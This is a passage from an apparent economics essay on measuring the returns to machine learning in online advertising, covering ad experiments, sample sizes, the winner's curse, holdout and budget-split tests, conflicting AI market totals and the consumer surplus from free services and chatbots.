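The estimated return on the ads had a wide margin of error, from −124 to −3 per cent, but the whole range is a loss. On average the ads lost money because most of the spending went on frequent eBay customers, who bought just as much without the ads. The ads did increase purchases by new and occasional customers.

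That difference between customers is the main reason the result may not hold for lesser-known sellers. Most of the people a small shop could reach have never heard of it, so they resemble eBay's new customers more than its regular ones. The shop's unpaid link may also be far down the results page, or missing. Even people who search for the shop by name may click on a rival's ad if the shop doesn't buy the ad space.

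Google had published a much more favourable estimate in 2011. It studied several hundred cases in which advertisers paused their search ads, and calculated that 89 per cent of the ad clicks were not replaced by clicks on unpaid links. However, Google sells these ads, and its estimate relied on a statistical model rather than random assignment. It also counted clicks, which may not lead to sales.

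The eBay result also complicates estimates of Google's return to machine learning. A search engine that charges by the click earns as much from someone who was going to eBay anyway as from someone the ad persuaded, and a model that predicts clicks accurately will identify both kinds of people. Some of the revenue it brings in may therefore be money that advertisers would not have spent if they had known how many of the clicks came from people who would have visited their sites anyway.

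### Why advertisers rarely know their return

eBay had an unusually large business on which to experiment. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), two economists examined 25 experiments by large American retailers and financial companies, which had together spent $2.8 million on the ads. The typical estimate of the return on investment had a margin of error more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that appeared to break even might have lost half its cost or made a profit of 50 per cent.

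The difficulty is that sales vary enormously from one person to the next, while a single campaign costs only a few cents per person and needs to change very little to pay for itself. The number of people a test needs in each group is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ (delta) is the difference in average sales per person that the advertiser wants to detect, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of sales, which measures how much they vary between people. The value of z₁ sets how often the test will report an effect when the ads do nothing, and z₂ sets how often it will detect a real difference of size δ. Researchers commonly use 1.96 for z₁ and 0.84 for z₂, which give rates of 5 per cent and 80 per cent respectively.

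The formula follows from the variance of an average. The average sales of n people have a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the result. The measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors (z₁) to rule out chance. For the measured difference to pass that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true difference, δ, must be 0.84 standard errors (z₂) above it. Therefore δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

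An earlier draft of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), describes a typical retail campaign. Over two weeks the average person spends $7 at the shop, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the shop keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so it must sell an extra 28 cents' worth of goods per person to break even and 35 cents' worth to earn a 25 per cent return on the ads.

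With σ = 75 and δ = 0.35, the formula gives 720,000 people in each group, enough to detect that a campaign with a 25 per cent return had any effect on sales. To tell whether the campaign made a profit, the advertiser has to distinguish 35 cents from the break-even 28 cents. This difference is a fifth of the 35 cents, so the test needs 25 times as many people.

| What the advertiser wants to distinguish | δ | People in each group |
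|---|---|---|
| A 25% return from no effect on sales | $0.35 | 720,000 |
| A 25% return from breaking even | $0.07 | 18 million |
| A 10% return from breaking even | $0.028 | 112.5 million |
| A 5% return from breaking even | $0.014 | 450 million |

The last test would need 900 million people, well over twice the population of the United States. Lewis and Rao calculated that only three of the 25 real experiments could reliably distinguish a 50 per cent return from breaking even. To do the same for a 10 per cent return, even the most precise experiment would have had to be seven times larger, and the typical retail experiment 61 times larger.

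An advertiser can measure the return on its ads more precisely by combining results from many campaigns. Small firms or new products may also have steadier sales relative to the effect of their ads, which would make that effect easier to measure. A platform can combine data from thousands of advertisers, as the study of Meta's tracking data did, and estimate the average return quite precisely. But an advertiser can't tell from that average whether to continue its own ads. Lewis and Rao found that similar companies in the same industry spent very different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if few of them could tell which amount was right.

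### Estimates without an experiment

Many advertisers compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't, instead of running experiments. In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that measures online audiences, called this method straightforward in the *Harvard Business Review* and used it to report a 300 per cent improvement among people who saw the ads.

Machine learning makes this comparison less reliable, because the platform's model shows ads to people who are likely to buy. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30. The ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see it were already one percentage point more likely to buy than those who don't, they would have made 60 more purchases per 6,000 people than the others even without the ad. The comparison then credits the ad with 61 sales instead of one. The better the model is at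 finding likely buyers, the larger this error can be.

Analysts try to remove the error by adjusting for differences between the two groups. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues tested such methods in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018), using 15 Facebook campaigns for which they also had experimental results. In half of the campaigns, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three. Most errors overstated the ads' effect, but some understated it.

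In a larger study, *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested the methods under more favorable conditions. They used 663 experiments, typically with about 7 million users each, and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They set aside each experiment's control group and tried to recover the experiment's result from the remaining users, only some of whom had seen the ad.

One method, matching, estimates how likely each person was to see the ad, then compares people who saw it with people who were about as likely to see it but didn't. The other, double machine learning, trains one model to predict who will see the ad and another to predict who will buy, then uses both to correct the comparison. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which an ad raised the rate of each action among the people who saw it.

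| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase or registration | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser can't correct these estimates by dividing them by a fixed number. For example, double machine learning gave a median estimate of −7 per cent for campaigns whose true lift in final steps was around 4 per cent. Both methods did worse when a campaign targeted people who had already dealt with the advertiser, many of whom would have bought anyway.

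Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models for the inaccurate estimates. Facebook runs billions of auctions a day and doesn't keep all the details that decided who saw which ad. Outside analysts have even less information, so their estimates are unlikely to be better. One of the three researchers worked at Meta, but the results were unfavorable to its ads, since the experiments found much smaller effects than the other methods did.

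A more promising approach is to learn from experiments on other campaigns. Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on 2,226 Meta experiments to predict what an experiment would have found for a campaign that never had one. Its predictions explained 88 per cent of the variation between campaigns in extra conversions per dollar. The usual industry method, which credits a sale to the last ad a person clicked in the previous week, explained 19 per cent.

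The improvement in decisions was smaller. The model led to a different decision from the experiment in 8 to 12 per cent of campaigns, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for the industry method. An advertiser can't build such a model from its own records, because building one requires results from many experiments.

### Adding up a year of launches

A platform can measure its own revenue more easily than an advertiser can measure the return on its ads. If the standard deviation of revenue per user is three times the average, then by the sample-size formula a test needs about 1.4 million users in each group to detect a 1 per cent gain. A large platform has hundreds of millions of users, but it runs many tests at once, and each test gets only some of those users.

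Platforms also combine the results of separate tests to estimate what a team achieved over a year and decide how much to invest in its work. If a team launches ten models and each raises revenue by 2 per cent in its test, the estimated combined gain is 1.02¹⁰ − 1, or about 22 per cent. If the true gain from each is only 1 per cent, the true combined gain is about 10 per cent.

An error of this size can arise even if every test is fair. Suppose the team develops 26 models, each of which would truly raise revenue by 1 per cent. It tests each one on two groups of 180,000 users, which gives a standard error of 1 percentage point, and launches any model with a measured gain above 1.3 per cent. About ten will pass by chance, with an average measured gain of 2 per cent, although they are no better than the other 16.

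When a company launches only the changes that score well in tests, those scores tend to exaggerate the true effects. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Each score is the true effect plus an error, and the high scores mostly come from tests in which the error was positive. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the exaggeration grows as tests get noisier or the launch threshold rises, and shrinks as the true effects get larger. It is therefore worst on a mature product, where most improvements are small.

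Under the winner's curse, a company can overestimate the value of the models it chose even when it chose the right ones. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in the winner's estimated value from the loss from picking an inferior version. In the paper's simulations, picking the version with the highest score worked well for avoiding that loss, even though the score was usually too high. Managers may therefore not need to correct the scores when they only have to choose a version, but they often do when they have to report how much it earned.

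One correction is to choose the winner using some users' results and measure it on the other users. Berman and colleagues found that a version of this worked best when the options were nearly equal. When one option was much better than the rest, the uncorrected score was more accurate. Corrections can also make an estimate so imprecise that a company can no longer tell whether the winner beats what it already has.

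Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, instead reduce each score according to how noisy the test was. The basic formula is

corrected gain = measured gain × v ÷ (v + s²)

where s is the test's standard error and v describes how widely true effects usually vary, which the company estimates from past experiments. If v and s² are both 1, a measured gain of 2 per cent becomes 1 per cent. The same rule would cut a gain of 10 per cent to 5, which is probably too harsh, because chance alone would almost never produce a score that high. Meta's method therefore makes v larger for extreme scores. In this example it would correct 2 per cent to about 1.1 and 10 per cent to about 9.6.

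The method did better than existing ones in simulations and on data from two parts of Meta's business. It still assumes that past experiments are a good guide to new ones. Repeating every successful test would avoid that assumption, but Mudd and colleagues say this would be prohibitively expensive on a large scale.

A long-run holdout group tests all the launches together in a single new experiment. For example, the company keeps a random 1 per cent of users on its January models and gives everyone else each new model as it launches. In December it compares revenue per user in the two groups. In the example of ten launches, the holdout would show a gain of about 10 per cent instead of 22, because the company did not use the holdout's results to decide what to launch. The comparison also accounts for improvements that overlap or wear off.

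Holdouts can also reveal slow changes in behaviour. Google's long-run experiments on search showed that people who saw poor ads gradually learned to ignore all ads. A two-week test would mostly have recorded the extra revenue from showing more ads. Google reported in 2015 that this work had led it to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

A holdout costs money, because the users in it get a worse product. If a platform earns $60 billion a quarter and 1 per cent of its users are on models that earn 10 per cent less, it gives up about $60 million a quarter. Engineers also have to keep the old models running. If those models are still trained on data that the newer ones helped to collect, the holdout group also benefits from the improvements, and the comparison understates the gain.

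A one-year holdout measures only that year's progress. A platform could measure the full value of machine learning only by giving some users a system with no learned predictions and keeping them on it long enough to see whether they and the advertisers left. The simulations of simpler recommendations at Netflix are a substitute for that experiment, which would be costly to run and unpleasant for the users.

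### Advertisers with one budget

Another problem with tests of advertising models, which can also distort a holdout, is that the two groups have different users but the same advertisers, who usually have a fixed amount to spend.

Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, give the example of an advertiser that has $100 to spend on ads costing $10 each, and already spends it all under the old model. The platform tests a better model on half its users. The new model finds more people in that half who are likely to be interested, so the advertiser buys six ads there and only four in the other half. The test shows revenue of $60 against $40, a gain of 50 per cent. But when the platform gives the new model to everyone, the advertiser still spends $100, so revenue doesn't change.

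Interference occurs when what happens in one group of an experiment affects the other. The new model draws ad spending away from the comparison group, which makes the old model look worse than it was. Liu and colleagues, who worked at LinkedIn, report that ignoring interference typically led to overestimating an effect by one to two times. Randomly choosing advertisers instead of users doesn't solve the problem, since those with the better model win auctions that the others would have won. Meta hasn't described the tests behind its reported gains in conversions well enough for outsiders to judge how much interference affected the results.

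A budget-split test prevents the two groups from competing for the same money. The platform randomly divides its users in half, divides every advertiser's budget in half, and runs two separate markets, one with the old model and one with the new. In the example, the advertiser has $50 in each market and spends all of it in both, so the test correctly shows no gain in revenue. If the advertiser could not spend its whole budget under the old model, the test would show any real increase.

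A platform could instead switch the whole market back and forth between the old and new models, so that the two never run at once. But spending also changes from week to week for other reasons, and one period can affect the next. LinkedIn compared this method with budget-split testing in two of its markets. For an effect that a budget-split test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting, switching had about a 5 per cent chance, the same as its chance of reporting an effect when there was none. Budget-split tests also revealed that some product changes were losing millions of dollars a year, losses that earlier tests had been too imprecise to detect.

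The design works only if an advertiser with half the budget and half the audience behaves like a smaller copy of the original. That assumption is reasonable for a large campaign in a market with millions of users. A small campaign may have too little money in each half for the bidding software to work normally, and the problem gets worse if the platform runs many tests. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) explains that tests run at the same time on the same users either interfere with one another or require further splits of the budget. The paper examines running tests in parallel in separate submarkets. Submarkets can differ in their advertisers and users, so a result from one may not apply to the whole market.

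Splitting budgets also hides the revenue a platform gains when advertisers respond to better results by spending more. If the new model led the advertiser in the example to raise its total budget from $100 to $120, the platform would put $60 in each market, and the comparison would still show no difference.

### Sales taken from rivals

A company can use a well-designed test to measure what it gains from a model, but not where the gain comes from. If better ads raise a shoe shop's sales by 5 per cent, people may be buying more shoes overall, or they may be buying the same number but fewer from other shops. The shop's test gives the same result in both cases. Similarly, when Meta earns more from a better ad model, some of the money may have moved from Google, television or newspapers, and an experiment on Meta's users can't show how much.

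The result also depends on what competitors are doing at the time. Gordon and colleagues note that in their Facebook experiments they assumed other advertisers would not react to a campaign. That is realistic for a few weeks, but rivals will eventually notice a permanent improvement and try to match it.

Suppose two retailers each make $10 million a year. A recommendation model costs $1 million a year, and its only effect is to move customers worth $2 million in profit from a rival that doesn't have one.

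| Who uses the model | First retailer's profit | Second retailer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 million | $10 million |
| Only the first | $11 million | $8 million |
| Both | $9 million | $9 million |

Once both retailers have the model, either could test it by switching it off for some of its customers. Each would find that the model brings in twice what it costs, because giving it up would save $1 million but lose $2 million of profit. Both results would be correct, even though each retailer earns $1 million less than it did before either had the model.

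## Adding up AI revenue and the benefits no one is paid for

A company's experiments can't show how much whole industries earn from machine learning, so people who compare cloud providers with advertising platforms often use market totals. Research firms and investors publish several totals for each year, and the best-known ones for 2025 range from $37 billion to almost $1.5 trillion.

### Four totals for one year

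An independent analyst, Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compared four of these totals.

| Who produced it | Total for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm | $37 billion | Business spending on generative AI: applications, models, training and supporting software |
| Dubach, from a census of 68 companies | $100 billion to $135 billion | AI revenue that companies disclosed or outsiders estimated, at the pace of late 2025 and early 2026, without chips |
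| IDC, a research firm | $307 billion | Business spending on software, hardware and services for AI of every kind |
| Gartner, a research firm | $1.478 trillion | Most of the above, plus chips, and phones and computers with AI features |

Dubach argues that the four totals measure different things and that each fits inside the next. The original sources support the first claim better than the second.

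Gartner (2025) published the largest total, a forecast for 2025, in September of that year. More than a quarter of it, $389 billion, is for smartphones and personal computers with AI features. A $1,200 phone with AI features adds $1,200 to the total, even if the buyer never uses those features. Generative AI models account for only $14.2 billion. By May 2026, Gartner (2026) had changed its categories and raised its 2025 total to $1.765 trillion. The increase was more than seven times Menlo's total.

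IDC's $307 billion is an even older forecast, from its *Worldwide GenAI 2025 Predictions* (2024). In October 2024, IDC (2024) also put 2025 AI spending at $227 billion. In *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024), IDC includes older predictive methods as well as generative AI, but counts an application only if AI is "central and critical" to how it works. Dubach reports that IDC later put 2025 spending on AI servers and storage at $318 billion, which is more than it had forecast for AI hardware, software and services combined.

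Menlo's $37 billion figure comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies and combined the answers with estimates of what AI companies earned. The total excludes chips, the cloud services that run models, and AI features inside existing software. Dubach treats it as American spending only, but Tully and colleagues say only that their survey was limited to the United States, and they compare the total with the global software market. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which its report ranks first among model developers.

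Dubach's steps from one total to the next are less rigorous than they appear. To get from Gartner's total to IDC's, he subtracts all of Gartner's $282 billion of AI services and $268 billion of AI servers, although IDC also counts services and servers. He then subtracts a remainder of $232 billion, which makes the two totals match.

Estimates differ widely even for generative AI alone. For 2025, Menlo's total is $37 billion and IDC's is $69 billion, while Gartner (2025) forecast $644 billion. Gartner's narrower category of spending on generative AI models can also mislead. In November 2026 Gartner forecast that this spending would rise by 82 per cent to $51 billion in 2027, which implies about $28 billion for 2026, yet Anthropic alone had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Gartner presumably counts much of what model developers sell as software or services.

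### Why advertising and search are missing

None of the four totals has a line for advertising or search. Advertisers buy clicks and sales from Meta and Google, not ranking models, and users pay nothing, so a survey of AI buyers would not record a purchase. Dubach lists Meta's AI revenue as undisclosed and adds nothing for it.

The omitted revenue could be larger than some of the totals. Meta's advertising and Google's search business together brought in about $420 billion in 2025. If machine learning was responsible for a tenth of that, it produced $42 billion, more than Menlo's entire total. A tenth is only an illustration, but the experiments in earlier sections make a share close to zero unlikely.

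Gartner counts the AI servers that technology companies buy, presumably including those Meta uses to rank advertisements. Its total would then include the cost of Meta's machine learning but not the revenue it brings in. Infrastructure makes up more than half of Gartner's revised total for 2025, and Gartner expects that share to reach 59 per cent in 2027.

These totals help companies that sell AI products estimate the size of their market. But they are a poor measure of who has gained most from machine learning, because they include nearly all of what sellers of computing earn from AI and almost none of what advertising platforms earn from it.

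### Counting the same money more than once

Adding up companies' revenues also counts some payments several times. Suppose a customer pays a software firm $100 for an AI product. The software firm pays a model developer $40, the developer pays a cloud provider $16, and the provider pays $8 to a chip supplier that buys nothing from anyone else.

| Business | Revenue | Payment to its supplier | Value added |
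|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Model developer | $40 | $16 | $24 |
| Cloud provider | $16 | $8 | $8 |
| Chip supplier | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| Total | $164 | $64 | $100 |

The revenues sum to $164, although the customer paid only $100. Value added, which is revenue minus what a business pays its suppliers, sums to $100. If the software firm bought the model developer, total revenue would fall to $124 with no change in what anyone produced. Adding up revenues therefore makes an industry of many separate companies look bigger than one in which a company like Google does everything itself.

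Value added isn't profit, because each business still has to pay its staff. The software firm in the example adds the most value but would lose money if it spent $65 on wages.

The overlap is large. Dubach's layers, from chips to applications, add up to about $465 billion a year, and he reduces this to about $123 billion by removing chips and resale. For example, Dell, Super Micro and HPE sell $73 billion of AI servers a year, but he counts only about $7 billion of that because most of a server's price pays for Nvidia's processors.

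To avoid double counting, Dubach subtracts $11 billion for OpenAI models that Microsoft resells and $7 billion for Anthropic models that Amazon and Google resell. Both amounts are assumptions rather than figures from published accounts. With other plausible amounts, his range could fall to between $85 billion and $115 billion or rise to between $115 billion and $145 billion. His report also gives two different net totals, $113.3 billion and $123 billion, and only the second matches the sum of his layers. The $11 billion doesn't cover the rent that OpenAI pays Microsoft for computers out of its own sales. If Microsoft's AI revenue includes that rent, Dubach still counts it twice.

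Accounting rules can also change the total. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, which keeps $10. If the developer is legally the main seller, it records $100 in revenue and the provider records $10, for a total of $110. If the provider is the main seller, it records $100 and the developer records $90, for a total of $190. Each company's profit is the same in both cases. Dubach notes that the industry hasn't settled which treatment is right for models sold through a cloud provider.

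Menlo's total may also count some money twice. It adds $19 billion for applications to $12.5 billion for access to models, but application companies pay for models out of what their customers pay them.

### Chips that last for years

Cloud providers buy chips in advance and use them for several years, but the simple example assumes that the provider buys $8 of chips each year. Suppose instead that it buys $40 of chips at the start and they last five years, while the customer still pays $100 every year. Depreciation is then $8 a year. The table gives each business's value added after subtracting depreciation.

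| Business | First year | Each of the next four years | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | $60 | $60 | $300 |
| Model developer | $24 | $24 | $120 |
| Cloud provider | $8 | $8 | $40 |
| Chip supplier | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| Total | $132 | $92 | $500 |

The chip supplier receives 30 per cent of the value added in the first year but 8 per cent over the five years. The first year exaggerates its long-run share, just as Nvidia's yearly profits exaggerate Nvidia's. But the five-year figure understates the supplier's share if customers stop paying after two years, because the supplier keeps its $40 while the cloud provider is left with chips that earn nothing.

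### What companies have to disclose

American and international accounting rules require a listed company to report the revenue and profit of its main divisions, called segments. These must be the divisions that its top decision-maker uses to run the business. In general, the company must report a division separately once it makes up 10 per cent of revenue, profit or assets. The company must also split its revenue into broad types and give its total spending on research and development.

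No rule requires companies to report AI separately. If Microsoft's chief executive manages AI and ordinary computing as one cloud business, Microsoft reports them as one. Dubach points out that the rules could then forbid Microsoft from reporting an AI segment, because its managers don't use that division. New American rules will require companies to break down their costs further in annual reports for 2027, into items such as pay and depreciation, but companies still won't have to separate AI costs from other costs.

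Companies that publish an AI revenue figure, as Microsoft does, define it themselves. According to Forrester's *The Latest Enterprise Software Earnings Reveals CIOs’ Risks And Leverage*, software companies increasingly count sales of renamed older products as "AI-influenced revenue". This lets a company report fast growth in AI without selling anything new.

Only four of the 68 companies in Dubach's census reported AI revenue, or something close to it, directly in their official filings. They were Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the specialist cloud CoreWeave, which all sell chips or computing. Dubach also calculates a stricter total of $63 billion to $73 billion, which he calls "audit-grade". The name is misleading because most of that total comes from unaudited figures that executives gave on calls with investors.

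Stricter rules could produce better figures for products that companies sell as AI, but not for a ranking model, whose contribution has to be estimated, usually from an experiment. A company could publish the results from its holdout groups, but auditors would find them much harder to check than a sale.

### What national statistics record

Gross domestic product (GDP) avoids most double counting because it adds up only final purchases, or equivalently the value added by every business. If a household buys the $100 AI product in the earlier example, GDP rises by $100. If a company buys it to help make shoes, the $100 is a cost of making the shoes and enters GDP through their price.

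Advertising works the same way. A shoe company's payment to Meta is a business cost, and statisticians count it as part of the value of the shoes. Meta's value added appears in the figures for its industry, which don't separate out the part that comes from machine learning. If better predictions lead advertisers to move money from television to Meta, Meta's revenue rises while GDP may stay the same. People who use Facebook or Google Search pay nothing, so GDP leaves out whatever they gain beyond the value of the advertising.

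Statisticians count software that a company develops for itself as investment, but they value it at cost. Suppose engineers who earn $10 million build a ranking model that adds $100 million a year to a platform's profit. The national accounts record about $10 million of investment. Any extra output appears later under the platform's industry, with no link to the model. Under the international guidelines for national accounts, revised in 2025, data counts as an asset and countries should identify AI separately within software. Most countries won't apply the guidelines until around 2030, and they will still mostly value such assets at cost.

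Purchases of chips and data centres are much easier to see. The Richmond Fed wrote that AI investment had become a larger contributor to economic activity than consumer spending. This can only be true of growth, since consumer spending is about two thirds of American GDP. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers, related equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025, but that category includes much besides AI, and the calculation doesn't subtract imports. When an American cloud provider buys $40 of processors made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $40, which leaves GDP unchanged.

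National statistics therefore have the same bias as the market totals. They record data centre construction promptly, but they count the profit from embedded machine learning under other industries and leave out most of what users gain from free services.

### How little innovators keep

Economists have long suspected that users receive most of the gain from new technology. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 per cent of that gain between 1948 and 2001.

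Nordhaus didn't follow individual inventions. He used the relationship between productivity and profits across American business, apart from farming. He reasoned that if innovators kept much of the gain, profits should rise when productivity grows quickly, and if competition passed the gain on, prices should fall instead. He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the gain from an innovation, and that this extra profit then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as others copy it. A simplified version of the arithmetic is

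share kept = initial share × r ÷ (r + d)

where d is the yearly rate at which the extra profit disappears and r is the discount rate, which makes a gain in the distant future count for less than one today. With an initial share of 7 per cent, d at 20 per cent and r at 9 per cent, innovators keep 2.2 per cent. With r at 4 per cent they keep only 1.2 per cent, because the gain to society lasts much longer than the profit.

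The estimate is an average over half a century and many industries, and its data end before Google and Facebook became large. A search engine with exclusive contracts and data that rivals can't obtain probably loses its extra profit more slowly than 20 per cent a year. If d were 5 per cent and the other numbers stayed the same, innovators would keep 4.5 per cent. Advertising platforms may keep more if their initial share is also higher, but even at several times Nordhaus's average, most of the gain would still go to others.

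### What users gain from free services and generative AI

To estimate consumer surplus from a free service, researchers usually ask people how much they would accept to give it up. In a typical choice experiment, a participant chooses between keeping a service for the next month and giving it up for, say, $20. The researchers vary the amount at random and see how many people accept each offer. If half would give up the service for $11, the median value is $11 a month. In some studies, researchers hold a few participants to their choices and pay those who chose the money, which gives everyone a reason to answer honestly.

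Estimates of what free services are worth to their users are often very large. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, found that the median American would want $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, put the value of ten digital services in 13 countries at more than $2.5 trillion a year, or about 6 per cent of those countries' combined GDP. Collis and others have proposed GDP-B, a measure that adds such benefits to GDP. They estimate that including Facebook alone would have raised yearly US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points between 2004 and 2017.

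The value of chatbots, measured by the same method, is growing fast. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports two surveys that asked American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month.

| Survey | Mean value per month | Median value per month | Adult users | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.40 | 98 million | $116 billion |
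| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.40 | 115 million | $172 billion |

Each total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier estimated the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They compared this with about $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) notes that $97 billion was about 0.33 per cent of GDP, less than its author would have expected.

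### Objections to the surveys

The gap between the mean and the median is the main reason to be careful with the $172 billion estimate. If every user valued chatbots at the median of $11.40, the total would be about $16 billion. If nine in ten users did, the rest would have to value them at about $1,140 a month on average to produce the reported mean. Some people who use AI for work all day may well value it that highly, but a small number of careless or exaggerated answers could also add tens of billions of dollars. The mean is the right number for calculating a total because it includes heavy users' gains, but it is much harder to measure reliably than the median.

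People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Someone who wants $100 to go without ChatGPT for a month may refuse to pay $20 for a subscription. Economists usually define consumer surplus by what people would pay, so surveys that ask what they would accept may overstate it.

The amount people would want for giving up a search engine depends heavily on what they could use instead. The figure of $17,530 for losing every search engine for a year works out at about $670 for two weeks. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the median Chrome user would have accepted $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks. The larger amount is for search as a whole, including the web pages that other people wrote, while the smaller is closer to what Google adds over its nearest rival. Neither amount isolates the value of machine learning, since both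 Google and Bing use it.

A high price for giving up a service doesn't prove that it makes people better off. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to deactivate their TikTok accounts for four weeks if other students stayed on it. But on average they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to deactivate. Many used TikTok mainly because others did, and an ordinary survey would have recorded the $59 as a benefit. Generative AI could have a weaker version of this problem if students or employees use it mainly to keep up with one another.

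The surveys don't count the gains to people who buy cheaper goods from a business that uses AI, or the losses to websites whose readers get their answers from a chatbot instead. Even with a large allowance for these problems, users probably gained more from generative AI than its developers did, because the developers were still making little or no profit.

### Why the most profitable layer can receive little of the benefit

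Suppose users would have paid up to $1,000 for the product that costs them $100 in the earlier example. The $900 difference is their consumer surplus. Suppose also that, from the $100 they pay, the chip supplier makes a profit of $6, the cloud provider and the software firm make $3 each, and the model developer breaks even. The chip supplier earns half of all the profit, but its $6 is less than 1 per cent of the $912 total benefit, which is the consumer surplus plus the profits.

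As in Teece's explanation, the profit goes to the business that is hardest to replace, here the chip supplier. The model developer may do more than anyone to make the product useful, but it makes no profit if a rival offers a similar model at cost. Users gain so much because competition keeps the price far below what they would be willing to pay.

The division of profit can therefore change quickly without users noticing. If a second company learns to make equally good chips, the first has to cut its price. Cloud providers keep the saving if computing is scarce. Otherwise, competition forces them to pass it on to developers, software firms and finally users. Profits shifted in a similar way as the internet grew. IDC (2026) notes that Cisco, which made networking equipment, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, when many companies selling over the internet were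 losing money. Amazon and Google later became far larger than the equipment suppliers.
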